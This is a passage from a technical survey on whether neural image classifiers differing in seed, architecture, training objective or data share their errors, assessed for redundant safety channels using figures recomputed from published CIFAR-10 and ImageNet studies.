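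Jiang and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-18s on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images each, with different starting weights. The networks misclassified 33.7% of test images on average, and pairs of them disagreed on 30.7%. On average, both networks in a pair were therefore wrong on at least 18.4% of the images, which is at least 54% of each network's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 11.4%. When the two networks in a pair were trained on separate halves of the training data instead, the error rate was 34.1% and disagreement rose only to 35.4%.

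As networks improve, these joint failures exceed the rate expected under independence by a larger factor. At p = 10%, the equality implies that both networks fail on at least 5% of inputs, five times the rate expected under independence. At p = 1%, it implies at least 0.5%, fifty times that rate. If the equality held at every level of accuracy, the second network would never be right on more than half of the inputs the first gets wrong. But most of the evidence comes from networks with error rates far above what would be acceptable in a safety channel, and the equality was less exact for simple networks trained on all of MNIST, where errors are rare.

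### Sixty thousand runs

Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. Almost all of this difference was due to luck on the particular test images. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that accuracy on new images of the same kind has a standard deviation of 0.03 points between runs, compared with 0.15 on the test set. Training many copies and keeping the one with the best test score would therefore barely improve accuracy on new images.

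Jordan explains the spread by "independent errors", meaning that knowing whether a run fails on one image barely helps predict whether the same run fails on another. For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks were right on one image and 60.7% on a second. If these results were independent, 22.0% would have been right on both, and 21.8% actually were. This independence is between the same network's errors on different images. A redundant system runs two networks on the same image, and over a whole test set their failures are far from independent.

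The joint failure rate follows from Jordan's figures, although the paper doesn't calculate it. If errors on different images are unrelated, an image with difficulty θ adds θ(1 − θ) to the variance in the number of failures per run. The observed spread on the 10,000 test images, after subtracting the part due to real differences between runs, implies an average θ(1 − θ) of about 0.0211. The average θ is the error rate, 0.0558. So

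E[θ²] = 0.0558 − 0.0211 = 0.0347

Two runs fail together on about 3.5% of the test images, eleven times the 0.31% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is therefore about 0.60, and each network shares about 62% of its errors with the other.

Accuracy varies little between runs partly because they fail on many of the same images. If every image were equally hard, the standard deviation on the test set would be 0.23 points instead of 0.15. The overlap is larger on ImageNet. Meding and colleagues measured a κ of around 0.7 between ResNet-18 variants, including variants that differed only in their starting weights. At that κ, two networks with 68% accuracy share about 80% of their errors, some of which are due to wrong labels.

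### The calibration argument

Jiang and colleagues use calibration to explain why two runs disagree with each other as often as a single run is wrong. Suppose we train a very large number of runs and collect the images that 30% of them classify as a cat and 70% as a dog. The set of runs is calibrated if 30% of those images are cats and 70% are dogs, and if the same match holds for every other percentage. Two runs drawn at random disagree on an image in this group with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. A single run is wrong, on average, on 70% of the cats and 30% of the dogs, so its error rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, also 42%. The rates match because the true label behaves like the prediction of one more run, so a run disagrees with the label as often as with another run.

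In the same example, the cats have a difficulty of 0.7 and the dogs 0.3, so both runs are wrong on 49% of the cats and 9% of the dogs. These joint failures make up 21% of the group, half of a single run's 42% error rate. So as long as runs disagree at all, calibration can hold only if images differ in difficulty.

Jordan proved that, for a calibrated two-class task, if runs hardly differ in true accuracy, the variance of the test error between runs is about p/(2n), where n is the number of test images. This is equivalent to two runs sharing half of their errors. Across 511 two-class tasks derived from CIFAR-10, the formula predicted the spread between runs almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The usual formula, p(1 − p)/n, which would hold if every image were equally hard, did far worse. These results seem to support the one-half figure better than the ten-class experiments do, because W is zero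 and there are many tasks, though the tasks all come from one small set of photographs.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) object that the argument is circular, because checking whether the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone with labels can measure the error rate directly. Their experiments are also evidence against assuming that calibration carries over from old data to new. They trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse as they included images with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement, which the calibration measures do not explain.

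Jiang and colleagues accept part of this criticism, and added the circularity as a caveat after reading a draft of it. They also show that the equality can hold without calibration. The objection is serious for an engineer who hopes to estimate joint failures on unlabelled road footage. It doesn't affect the formula for j when p and d are both measured, because the formula is only arithmetic, but an engineer with labels can count the joint failures directly.

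*On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2024) offers a later explanation that does not rely on calibration. They extracted the patterns that 20 ResNet-18s had learned from random subsets of CIFAR-10. The more images contained a pattern, the more of the networks had learned it. This suggests that all runs learn the common patterns, while each learns a different selection of the rare ones. In a simplified mathematical model built on this idea, disagreement is close to the error rate only for certain proportions of common and rare patterns. To test the model, they sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how blue they were and trained networks on each fifth separately. Error exceeded disagreement by 5 percentage points on the full dataset and by 5 to 10 on the fifths. In the fifth with the largest gap, the error rate was 41% and disagreement 31%, so the networks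 shared at least 62% of their errors. These moderate gaps make a second seed less useful than it would be if disagreement equalled the error rate.

### Two runs from one pretrained network

When two channels start from the same pretrained network, as they often do, the seed changes much less. Jiang and colleagues studied such pairs on PACS, a dataset with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on one kind of picture several times, each with a different seed. The starting weights differed only in the last layer, but the order of the data and the random alterations to the images also varied. They tested the networks on all four kinds of picture. The last two columns give minimum values, calculated from the formula for j with W set to zero because Jiang and colleagues did not report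 W.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error rate | Disagreement | Joint failure rate, at least | Share of errors in common, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.8% | 34% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 26% | 25% | 13% | 50% |
| Photographs | Paintings | 33% | 26% | 20% | 60% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67% | 21% | 57% | 84% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 72% | 25% | 59% | 83% |

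The first row is the most favourable to redundancy. On photographs like those in training, the networks disagreed more often than they erred, so the guaranteed overlap in their errors falls to about a third. Even so, they fail together at least 14 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

On cartoons, the equality fails badly. The networks trained on photographs disagreed with each other on only 21% of the cartoons, but each was wrong on 67%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 46%. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the two networks would have gone off less often on cartoons than on paintings, even though the error rate was twice as high on cartoons. ResNet-50s trained on the photographs without pretraining disagreed on 44% of the cartoons and were wrong on 73%, so pretraining made the networks slightly more accurate on cartoons and much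 more likely to agree.

The test imitates a situation that redundancy is supposed to cover, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. However, a car will rarely have to classify cartoons, and five pairs of networks per kind of picture is a small sample.

Jordan also trained two language models, BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large, 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same, with each model starting from the same pretrained weights every time. The runs of BERT-Base were about equally good, with an estimated standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.2 percentage points. For BERT-Large it was 2.1 points, so some runs really were worse than others. A second channel using BERT-Large could therefore be a bad run, and choosing among runs by test score would help. Jordan does not report how often two runs of either model fail on the same sentences.

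These experiments date from 2019 to 2024 and used networks that are small by current standards, so they cannot show how much the errors of two fine-tuned copies of a much larger pretrained network overlap. The PACS results are a reason to measure that overlap on unfamiliar inputs as well as on the usual test set.

### Why a vote among seeds still helps

Combining runs with different seeds improves accuracy, despite the shared errors. In one of Jordan's experiments, networks trained without data augmentation (randomly flipped, shifted or partly masked copies of the images) were right on about 87.5% of the test images, and an ensemble of them was right on 91.2%. Networks trained with augmentation on a fifth of the data were equally accurate individually, but their ensemble reached only 89.8%. The networks trained without augmentation also varied more from run to run, which is consistent with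 their sharing fewer mistakes.

An ensemble that takes the most common answer improves accuracy on images that single runs only sometimes get wrong. Suppose there are two possible answers and θ is the probability that a run fails on a given image. If 10% of images are borderline, with θ = 0.3, another 4% are hard, with θ = 0.95, and no run ever fails on the rest, a single network fails on 3% + 3.8% = 6.8% of images. A vote among very many runs is right on every borderline image and wrong on every hard one, so it fails on 4%. This large improvement in average accuracy comes entirely from the borderline images. On the hard ones, the vote does slightly worse than a single network, which is right 5% of the time.

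A system that needs only one channel to be right benefits from those occasional successes. But two runs still both fail on 90% of the hard inputs, and ten runs all fail on 60% of them. If most of the danger comes from the hard inputs, the improvement in average accuracy is a misleading measure of the protection extra seeds provide.

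## Networks with different architectures trained on the same data

When a second seed adds too little, an engineer's next option is usually a different architecture, which needs no new data. Developers have published dozens of architectures already trained on ImageNet. In Littlewood and Miller's model, changing the architecture replaces the variance of one difficulty function with the covariance of two, so it helps only to the extent that the two architectures tend to fail on different images.

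### Sixty-six networks on one test set

In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet, VGG, Inception, ResNet and DenseNet designs. For each of the 2,145 pairs, they calculated the share of images on which both networks were right or both were wrong. The average was 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if errors were independent. They argue that this similarity partly explains why years of testing on the same ImageNet images had not led researchers to pick networks that merely suited those images, since trying many similar networks doesn't amount to many separate attempts.

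These averages correspond to a κ of about 0.6. The networks' average accuracy was 75.6%, so both networks in a typical pair were wrong on about 17% of the images, compared with 6% if their errors were independent, and each shared nearly 70% of its errors with the other. This conversion is rough because the networks' accuracies differ widely, and unequal accuracy lowers κ. All 66 networks were wrong on 4.7% of the images. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels on 5.83% of the same test set, so wrong labels may explain much of that 4.7%.

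Mania and Sra (2020) later analyzed the same 66 networks in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* For each pair, they counted the images that the weaker network got right and the stronger got wrong. This measure is closer to what an engineer needs, because these are the images on which a weaker backup could correct the main channel's error. They made up less than 9% of the test set for every pair, and less than 5% for 76% of the pairs. The share was largest when the two networks were about equally accurate.

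If two networks of average accuracy made errors independently, the first would be right and the second wrong on about 18% of examples. At the 9% limit, two such networks share 63% of their errors and have a κ of 0.51. At 5%, they share 80% and κ is 0.73. Any pair of average accuracy in the collection therefore has a κ above 0.5, however different the two architectures are.

Mania and colleagues also compared architectures that a search program had designed for CIFAR-10. Twenty of these designs, picked at random, had an average accuracy of 96.8%, and pairs of them were both right or both wrong on an average of 97.5% of the images. This means both networks in a pair were wrong on about 2% of the images, or 61% of each network's errors. In Jordan's experiment, which changed only the seed, two runs of the same network on CIFAR-10 shared about 62% of their errors. The two studies used networks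 of different accuracy, and the search program built all its designs from the same components. Still, rearranging those components seems to have made the errors differ no more than changing the seed would.

### Convolutional networks compared with each other and with people

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks, all trained on ImageNet, with ten people. The people and networks sorted pictures into 16 categories. The pictures were 160 edge drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Average κ was somewhat higher for networks of the same family, such as two ResNets, than for networks from different families, but it was high in both cases. On the edge drawings, two networks from different families, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, had the highest κ, 0.793.

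The κ of 0.793 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 is probably inflated by chance, because it is the largest of 120 pairs and was measured on only 160 images. The networks also did very badly on the drawings, with accuracies between 14% and 38%, where guessing would give 6%. DenseNet-121 was wrong on 76% of them and ResNet-18 on 80%, so a κ of 0.793 means that both failed on about 74%. Independent networks with the same failure rates would both fail on 61%. The result comes from two networks that got most images of an unfamiliar kind wrong, and a safety channel should rarely be in that position.

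On the texture-and-shape pictures, which are a larger sample, κ between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S was 0.711, compared with an average of 0.331 between two people. CORnet-S is a recurrent network, meaning that it feeds some of its results back into earlier steps, and its designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Despite this fairly drastic change of architecture, it made much the same errors as a standard ResNet.

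κ between people and ResNet-50 was only 0.068, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and networks very likely use different strategies. They may be right, but the low κ is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it named the shape, which people did 78% of the time and ResNet-50 did 18% of the time. With those accuracies, κ cannot exceed about 0.12. The accuracies already show the difference in strategy, and κ adds little to them, since the networks mostly went by texture.

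### Convolutional networks against transformers

All the networks discussed so far predate the vision transformer, which differs from a convolutional network more than a ResNet differs from a DenseNet. In *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety* (2022), Filipiuk and Singh compared the two types for use in redundant systems. They used two ConvNeXts (modern convolutional networks), two vision transformers and two MLP-Mixers. A Mixer cuts the picture into patches as a transformer does, but exchanges information between them through plain fully connected layers. All six networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and then trained further on ImageNet itself. Filipiuk and Singh combined the networks in pairs by averaging their outputs.

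On ordinary ImageNet images, a ConvNeXt and a transformer made more diverse errors than two networks of the same type. (The main diversity score for a pair is half its error inconsistency.) The smaller ConvNeXt also gained more from being paired with the smaller transformer than with the larger ConvNeXt, even though the larger ConvNeXt was more accurate. On average across many kinds of image corruption, mixed pairs did better than pairs of ConvNeXts or pairs of transformers.

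Strong blurring hurt the transformers least. Low contrast barely hurt the ConvNeXts, while the other networks did much worse. On blurred pictures, the two ConvNeXts' errors were more similar than those of the smaller ConvNeXt and the smaller transformer, by every measure including κ. Replacing the smaller transformer in an all-transformer pair with a less accurate ConvNeXt made the pair more diverse and more accurate.

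By the same measures, the Mixers looked like the most independent networks, mainly because they were wrong so often. On around 30% to 40% of blurred images, they were wrong while another network was right. The larger Mixer was also 5 percentage points less accurate than the smaller one on ordinary images, so its κ and diversity scores with the other networks differed too. Yet a score based on the probabilities the networks assigned to the correct answer suggested that the two Mixers behaved much alike. Filipiuk and Singh warn that the measures can be misleading when one network is much worse than the other.

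Ensemble accuracy can also mislead. On low-contrast images, the smaller Mixer was almost 20 points less accurate than the larger transformer, yet its ensemble with the larger ConvNeXt was slightly more accurate than the transformer's. Filipiuk and Singh call this intriguing and leave it unexplained. One possibility is that a poor network is also unsure, so the average follows the more confident network. The pair would then do well even though the weaker network corrected none of the other's errors.

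The comparison of ConvNeXts and transformers avoids most of this problem because their accuracies on ordinary pictures were closer. But it used only two networks of each type, trained by different groups. Training settings such as data augmentation probably differed along with the architecture, and may explain part of the effect.

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) found very little difference between convolutional networks and transformers on images of objects made up of separate dots or line segments. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.49% accuracy and transformers 31.24%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two types differed significantly in only one test condition. These results don't give an error correlation, because networks with equal accuracy can fail on different images, but they show that an unusual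 kind of image need not favour either type.

### Mixed ensembles of three

Filipiuk and Singh's results favour mixing architectures. A year later, *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, by Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, gave weaker support for it. They tested all 364 possible ensembles of three from 14 networks, including convolutional networks, transformers and designs found by automated search. When they averaged the members' outputs, some ensembles did better than their best member and others did worse, on both ordinary and corrupted pictures. With majority voting on ordinary pictures, the vast majority did worse than their best member. Ensembles whose members disagreed more tended to gain less. On corrupted pictures, the members' average accuracy predicted the gain better than any diversity score.

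Much of this probably comes from unequal accuracy. A vote between one good network and two mediocre ones can easily be less accurate than the good one alone, and networks of unequal quality also disagree more. Littlewood and colleagues had warned of this for software. The finding is a fair objection to adding whatever architecture is at hand, but it is weak evidence about combining three equally good ones.

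Rosales and colleagues also found that an ensemble of three different architectures gave more varied answers than three ResNet-50s trained together under a penalty for similar predictions. They measured variety with an index that is 0 when all members give the same answer and rises as their answers diverge. On pictures that the ensemble got wrong, the mixed architectures scored 0.51 and the ResNet-50s 0.46. With a corruption called Lines, the scores were 0.77 and 0.69. The mixed ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures, at 78.2% against 76.1%.

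This index also rises when two networks give different wrong answers, even though their joint failure rate stays the same. The diversity penalty didn't make the ResNet-50s more resistant to corruption. A training objective that balanced the accuracy of the whole ensemble against its members' accuracy did better on three of the four corruptions.

Rosales and colleagues draw on Littlewood and Miller for the idea that different difficulty functions should lead to negatively correlated failures. Littlewood and Miller's model allows negative correlation but does not predict it, and the κ values between architectures on ImageNet suggest a large positive covariance.

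### A contrary result from the stock market

The clearest published case that architecture matters comes from finance. In *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Ensemble Learning for S&P 500 Directional Prediction*, Weinberg (2025) trained five kinds of model on each of seven market instruments, such as the S&P 500 share index, gold and the VIX index of expected volatility, to predict whether the price would rise or fall the next day. Weinberg then correlated the predictions of the nine models, out of 35, that were more than 52% accurate. Models of the same kind trained on different instruments had an average correlation of 0.61. Models of different kinds had an average correlation of 0.38, and it was about as low when they were trained on the same instrument. Weinberg concludes that architecture matters more than data.

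These are correlations between predictions, and the 0.61 can't serve as an error correlation. There was only one model of each kind per instrument, so every pair used to calculate the 0.61 involves two instruments. If both models predict a rise, one may be right and the other wrong. The distinction hardly matters for two models that predict the same instrument, because with only two possible answers they agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong.

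Only two of the five kinds are neural networks: an LSTM, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and a small transformer. Weinberg lists error correlations of 0.61 and 0.52 for pairs with the same network design, and 0.38 and 0.41 for an LSTM and a transformer trained on the same instrument. Pairs with the same design are therefore also more correlated when only the neural networks are compared. But there are only four such pairs, and with 286 test predictions, each correlation is uncertain by up to about 0.1 either way.

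The task is also barely predictable. The nine selected models averaged 54.7% accuracy, and all 35 averaged 50.4%. A vote among the best seven reached 60.1%, and the best single model reached 57.0%. Weinberg gives a 95% interval of 56.8% to 63.4% for the vote, but an interval based on 286 predictions should be roughly 54% to 66%, so the vote may be no better than the best model.

In image recognition, networks share errors largely because some pictures are much harder than others. If hardly any trading day is easy to predict, difficulty varies little, and the correlations mostly reflect the models' own tendencies, such as predicting a rise after several rises. Architecture should have its greatest influence in that case. Weinberg's result is therefore reasonable evidence that different architectures have different tendencies, but poor evidence about images that are hard for any architecture.

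### Why the effect is real but limited

A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so when an object moves left, its pattern of responses moves left too. A transformer has to learn this regularity from examples. Because of such differences in built-in assumptions, the two architectures can have difficulty with different images. Filipiuk and Singh cite earlier experiments in which transformers handled covered or rearranged image patches better than convolutional networks did and relied less on local texture.

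They also cite tests with images that an attacker had altered to fool a particular network. These images fooled other networks of the same architecture, but lowered the accuracy of networks with the other architecture by only a few percentage points. This is strong evidence that each architecture has its own weaknesses. However, an attacker searches for those weaknesses, and ordinary failures may have other causes.

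Shared data and a shared objective tend to make the errors of two different architectures more correlated, because both networks are missing the same examples and are trained to give the same answers.

Suppose 5% of images are hard for any network trained on a given dataset, with θ = 0.9. Another 3% are hard only for design A and a different 3% only for design B, with θ = 0.5, and neither design fails on anything else. Each design then has a failure rate of 6%. Two networks of design A fail together on 4.8% of images, and one of each design on 4.05%, compared with 0.36% if their failures were independent. Replacing one A network with a B network eliminates joint failures on the images that are hard only for A, but this reduces the joint failure rate by only about a sixth and κ from 0.79 to 0.65.

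How much a second design helps depends on the conditions. If fog lowers the contrast and makes many more pictures hard for only one design, the other design will be right on a larger share of that design's failures. In an example from Rosales and colleagues, ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, and Swin-Base, a transformer, had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures (82.9% and 83.3%), but were right on 51.9% and 58.7% of pictures with the Lines corruption. A test on clear pictures alone could miss this kind of benefit.

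### The effect at equal accuracy

The available figures for convolutional networks are fairly consistent. Two networks that differ only in seed have a κ of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on ImageNet. The designs from the search program also have a κ of about 0.6 on CIFAR-10, and the altered architectures in Meding and colleagues' experiment stayed near 0.7 on ImageNet. For ImageNet networks that are all about 76% accurate, κ is above 0.5, based on figures from Mania and Sra. Changing the convolutional architecture therefore seems to lower κ by 0 to 0.2, and probably by less than 0.1 if the designs are closely related.

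At 76% accuracy, two networks share 77% of their errors when κ is 0.7, 70% when it is 0.6, and 62% when it is 0.5. So out of every 100 failures of the main channel, a different convolutional network would cover at most about 15 more than a second copy of the same network, and quite possibly fewer than ten more.

The estimate for a convolutional network paired with a transformer is much less firm. Filipiuk and Singh's results suggest that this change separates errors more than changing only the seed or size would, but the size of the difference is uncertain because they compared only six networks, with partly different training histories. Research comparing networks with the human brain suggests that architecture has a small effect. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites a 2024 comparison by Conwell and others, who found that convolutional networks and transformers matched activity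 in the human visual system about equally well after matched training. The training objective and the images made more difference. But two networks can resemble the brain equally well and still fail on different images.

Better-matched pairs now exist. *MAPS* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-Base at 84.06% accuracy and Swin-Base at 83.58%, both trained on the standard ImageNet set with the same type of objective. Measuring κ between several seeds of each, on all 50,000 validation images, would give a far better estimate of the architecture effect. The labels would need correcting first, because at 84% measured accuracy the known wrong labels alone could give two otherwise independent networks a κ of about 0.33.

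## Networks trained by different methods and on different data

Networks with different architectures still share most of their errors when they learn the same task from the same photographs. The remaining ways to vary the networks are to change the training objective, the photographs, or both. The effects of these changes became easier to study around 2021, when networks such as CLIP, which learn from captioned pictures from the web, reached about the same ImageNet accuracy as an ordinary ResNet.

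### Eighty-two networks and one reference

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 networks and paired each with the same reference, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They sorted the pairs by how the second network differs from the reference:

- only in its starting weights
- in its hyperparameters, meaning training settings such as the learning rate (51 networks)
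- in its architecture (17 networks)
- in its training objective (2 networks)
- in its dataset, usually a much larger one (12 networks)

Their main analysis uses only networks with an accuracy of 74% to 78%, so unequal accuracy hardly distorts it. They report error inconsistency. κ equals one minus the observed inconsistency divided by the inconsistency expected under independence, so it is easy to calculate from their figures. The last column does this, taking the reference to be 76.5% accurate. (The paper also gives 76.2%, which would change κ by less than 0.01.)

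| Difference from the reference | Networks in the accuracy band | Error inconsistency | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 8.5% | 0.76 |
| Hyperparameters | 26 | 8.5% to 11.3% | 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Architecture | 17 | 10.3% to 14.7% | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Objective | 2 | 12.5% and 12.8% | 0.66 and 0.65 |
| Dataset | 4 | 12.5% to 23.0% | 0.37 to 0.65 |

Average inconsistency rises from each row to the next. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues conclude that errors become less correlated as training methods diverge.

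The network least like the reference is ALIGN, which, like CLIP, learned to match pictures with captions. This contrastive training pushes the network to give a picture and its own caption similar internal descriptions, and a picture and another picture's caption different ones. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues used ALIGN zero-shot, without any training on ImageNet's labels. The network compares each photograph with short texts naming the 1,000 categories and picks the best match.

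ALIGN is 75.5% accurate when used this way. Averaging its outputs with those of the ResNet-50 gives 83.4%, while averaging two ResNet-50s with different seeds gives only 77.3%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues calibrated the networks' confidence before averaging, so when two networks disagree, the average usually matches the more confident one. By their figures, the average was right on roughly 82% of the images that only one of ALIGN and the ResNet-50 got right, compared with about 61% for the two ResNet-50s. So ALIGN makes different mistakes from the ResNet-50, and its confidence is also a better guide to which network is right.

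### How far from independent

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues describe errors like these as "uncorrelated", which is too strong. If the ResNet-50 and ALIGN failed independently, the first alone would be right on 0.765 × 0.245 = 18.7% of the images and the second alone on 0.235 × 0.755 = 17.7%. The inconsistency would then be 36.5%, but it is only 23.0%. The joint failure rate is half of what remains after subtracting the inconsistency from the sum of the two error rates:

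j = (0.235 + 0.245 − 0.230) / 2 = 0.125

Independence would give 0.235 × 0.245 = 0.058, so the two networks fail together more than twice as often as independent ones would. The error correlation is

ρ = (0.125 − 0.058) / 0.182 ≈ 0.37

It would be accurate to call the networks' errors "less correlated". Wrong labels may explain part of the remaining correlation. In the limiting case, where every known wrong label in the test set counted as an error against both networks, excluding those images would lower ρ to about 0.22.

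ALIGN is still a much better backup for the ResNet-50 than a second seed or another architecture. Of every 100 images that the ResNet-50 gets wrong, ALIGN gets 47 right, compared with 17 for a ResNet-50 trained from a different seed and an average of 25 for the 17 other architectures. A network as accurate as ALIGN whose errors were independent of the ResNet-50's would get about 75 right. ALIGN is right and the slightly more accurate ResNet-50 is wrong on 11% of the whole test set. No pair of ImageNet classifiers that Mania and Sra analyzed reached 9% on this measure.

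### Man-made objects and nature

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared the strengths of the ResNet-50 with those of CLIP-S, a smaller CLIP network whose final layer they had trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP-S tended to do better on man-made objects, and the ResNet-50 on animals and other natural subjects. Another architecture trained on ImageNet had its own strengths, but they did not follow groups of categories in this way.

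They suspect that CLIP's photographs are responsible, because these were collected independently of ImageNet's and in a very different way. A comparison in their appendix supports this: SimCLR, which was also trained contrastively but on ImageNet's photographs, showed the same split with CLIP-S between man-made objects and nature. If the contrastive objective caused the split, it should not appear between these two networks. Their architectures also differ, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

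Some grouping by subject also appears among networks trained on ImageNet. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, Roth, Thede and colleagues (2023) drew 466 random pairs from 301 such networks and counted the images that one network got right and the other got wrong. Even when the first network was up to 20 percentage points less accurate, on around 2% of all images it was right and the better one was wrong. These images tended to come from a few related categories, especially when the first network was much weaker. The 2% is small compared with the figure for CLIP-S used zero-shot, which is 13 points less accurate than the ResNet-50. By Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' figures, CLIP-S is right and the ResNet-50 wrong on almost 7% of all images. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Roth and colleagues' figure applies to even larger gaps in accuracy.

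Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried to exploit such strengths by trusting CLIP-S more on man-made objects, but this corrected fewer than 15 additional images out of 50,000. Averaging the calibrated outputs had presumably already captured most of the benefit.

### Weaknesses of the ranking

A change of objective ranks above a change of architecture on the evidence of two networks, SimCLR and DeiT-Tiny. SimCLR learns to describe two altered copies of the same picture (cropped or recoloured, for example) alike and different pictures differently. DeiT-Tiny is a small transformer that learned partly by imitating another network's answers. Both fall within the range of the architecture row. Three Inception networks and a vision transformer, all trained on ImageNet's labels, have a lower κ with the reference than SimCLR does.

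The results for SimCLR and DeiT-Tiny can't establish that the training objective matters more than the architecture, because neither network isolates the effect of the objective. After its contrastive training, SimCLR was trained further on ImageNet's labels, so it finished on the same task as the reference. DeiT-Tiny has a different architecture from the reference, and its κ of 0.66 is higher than the ordinary vision transformer's 0.60.

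Only four of the twelve networks in the dataset category are in the accuracy band. One is a vision transformer trained on the labels of the larger ImageNet-21k. Its κ with the reference is 0.65, about the same as SimCLR's, so adding more photographs of a similar kind seems to have little effect. The other three, two CLIP networks and ALIGN, differ from the reference in both objective and data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that the most inconsistent networks tend to differ in both, and usually in architecture and hyperparameters too.

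The two networks with the lowest κ, ALIGN at 0.37 and the larger CLIP at 0.40, were also the two used zero-shot. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave ALIGN a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose to 84.7% and its κ with the ResNet-50 rose to 0.47. The same change raised the larger CLIP's κ to 0.48. Both networks were now much more accurate than the ResNet-50, which by itself should have lowered κ. Learning from ImageNet's labels therefore made their errors more like the ResNet-50's, even though only the last layer changed.

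One possible reason is that both networks picked up the same regularities in ImageNet's photographs. Another is that they learned its labelling habits, such as which of several objects in a picture the label usually names. A zero-shot network has not had the chance to learn those habits, so it will score lower. If labelling habits explain much of the difference, ALIGN's low correlation is weaker evidence of how differently it recognises objects, and a car would gain less from using it than the ImageNet figures suggest.

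### Supervised networks with other data

Some of the networks outside the accuracy band allow a better comparison of objective and data. BiT-1k was trained on JFT, Google's collection of labelled photographs, and then on ImageNet, so it changes the data but keeps a supervised objective. It can be compared with ALIGN and the larger CLIP with final layers trained on ImageNet, and with EfficientNet-B3, which was trained on ImageNet alone. All four are more accurate than the ResNet-50, so the share of their errors that the ResNet-50 could correct is the more useful figure.

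| Network | Objective and main training data | Accuracy | κ with the ResNet-50 | Share of its errors that the ResNet-50 gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | Labels, ImageNet | 80.9% | 0.66 | 19% |
| BiT-1k | Labels, JFT | 82.9% | 0.51 | 28% |
| ALIGN | Captions, web pictures | 84.7% | 0.47 | 28% |
| CLIP-L | Captions, web pictures | 85.0% | 0.48 | 26% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies and inconsistencies that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues report. BiT-1k differs from the reference about as much as the caption-trained networks do, although all of its training used labels. Another version of BiT, trained only on JFT, had an accuracy of only 65.6% with a simple mapping from JFT's categories to ImageNet's, but it was right on 35% of the images that the ResNet-50 got wrong. Zero-shot CLIP-S, with an accuracy of 63.3%, was right on 29% of them.

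This is the paper's best evidence that the data matter more than the objective. It comes from only a few networks of different sizes, and no two were trained on the same large dataset with different objectives. But it fits poorly with the idea that contrastive training is what makes the networks' errors differ.

Every pair in the study also includes the same ResNet-50, so the figures show how far ALIGN and CLIP each are from that network but not from each other. Two caption-trained networks may well share many errors that the ResNet-50 doesn't make. There is a hint of such a problem in the ensemble results. Adding zero-shot ALIGN improved EfficientNet-B3 from 80.9% to 84.9%, but BiT-1k only from 82.9% to 83.2%. BiT-1k may share more errors with ALIGN than EfficientNet-B3 does, or it may have been too confident for ALIGN to correct, and the ensemble's accuracy can't distinguish between these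 explanations.

The ranking is therefore reliable mainly at its ends. A network trained on a separately collected dataset shares fewer errors with an ImageNet network than one trained from a second seed or with any other architecture in the study. It is unclear whether changing the architecture or the training objective, which rank in between, reduces shared errors more.

### Supervised and contrastive training on the same photographs

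To isolate the effect of the training objective, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2020) kept the training images the same. In *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models*, they compared 24 networks trained on ImageNet's labels with eight self-supervised networks, which learned from the images without labels. All eight were ResNet-50s trained contrastively, including three versions of SimCLR. A final layer trained on the labels then converted their internal representations into categories.

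The test pictures were the same edge drawings, silhouettes and texture-and-shape pictures as in the comparison of convolutional networks with people. On all three types of picture, κ between a supervised and a self-supervised network was as high as between two supervised or two self-supervised networks. Most of the self-supervised networks also relied more on texture than on shape, as ordinary ImageNet networks do. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that replacing labels with a contrastive objective has little effect on what a network learns, at least for the contrastive methods of the time.

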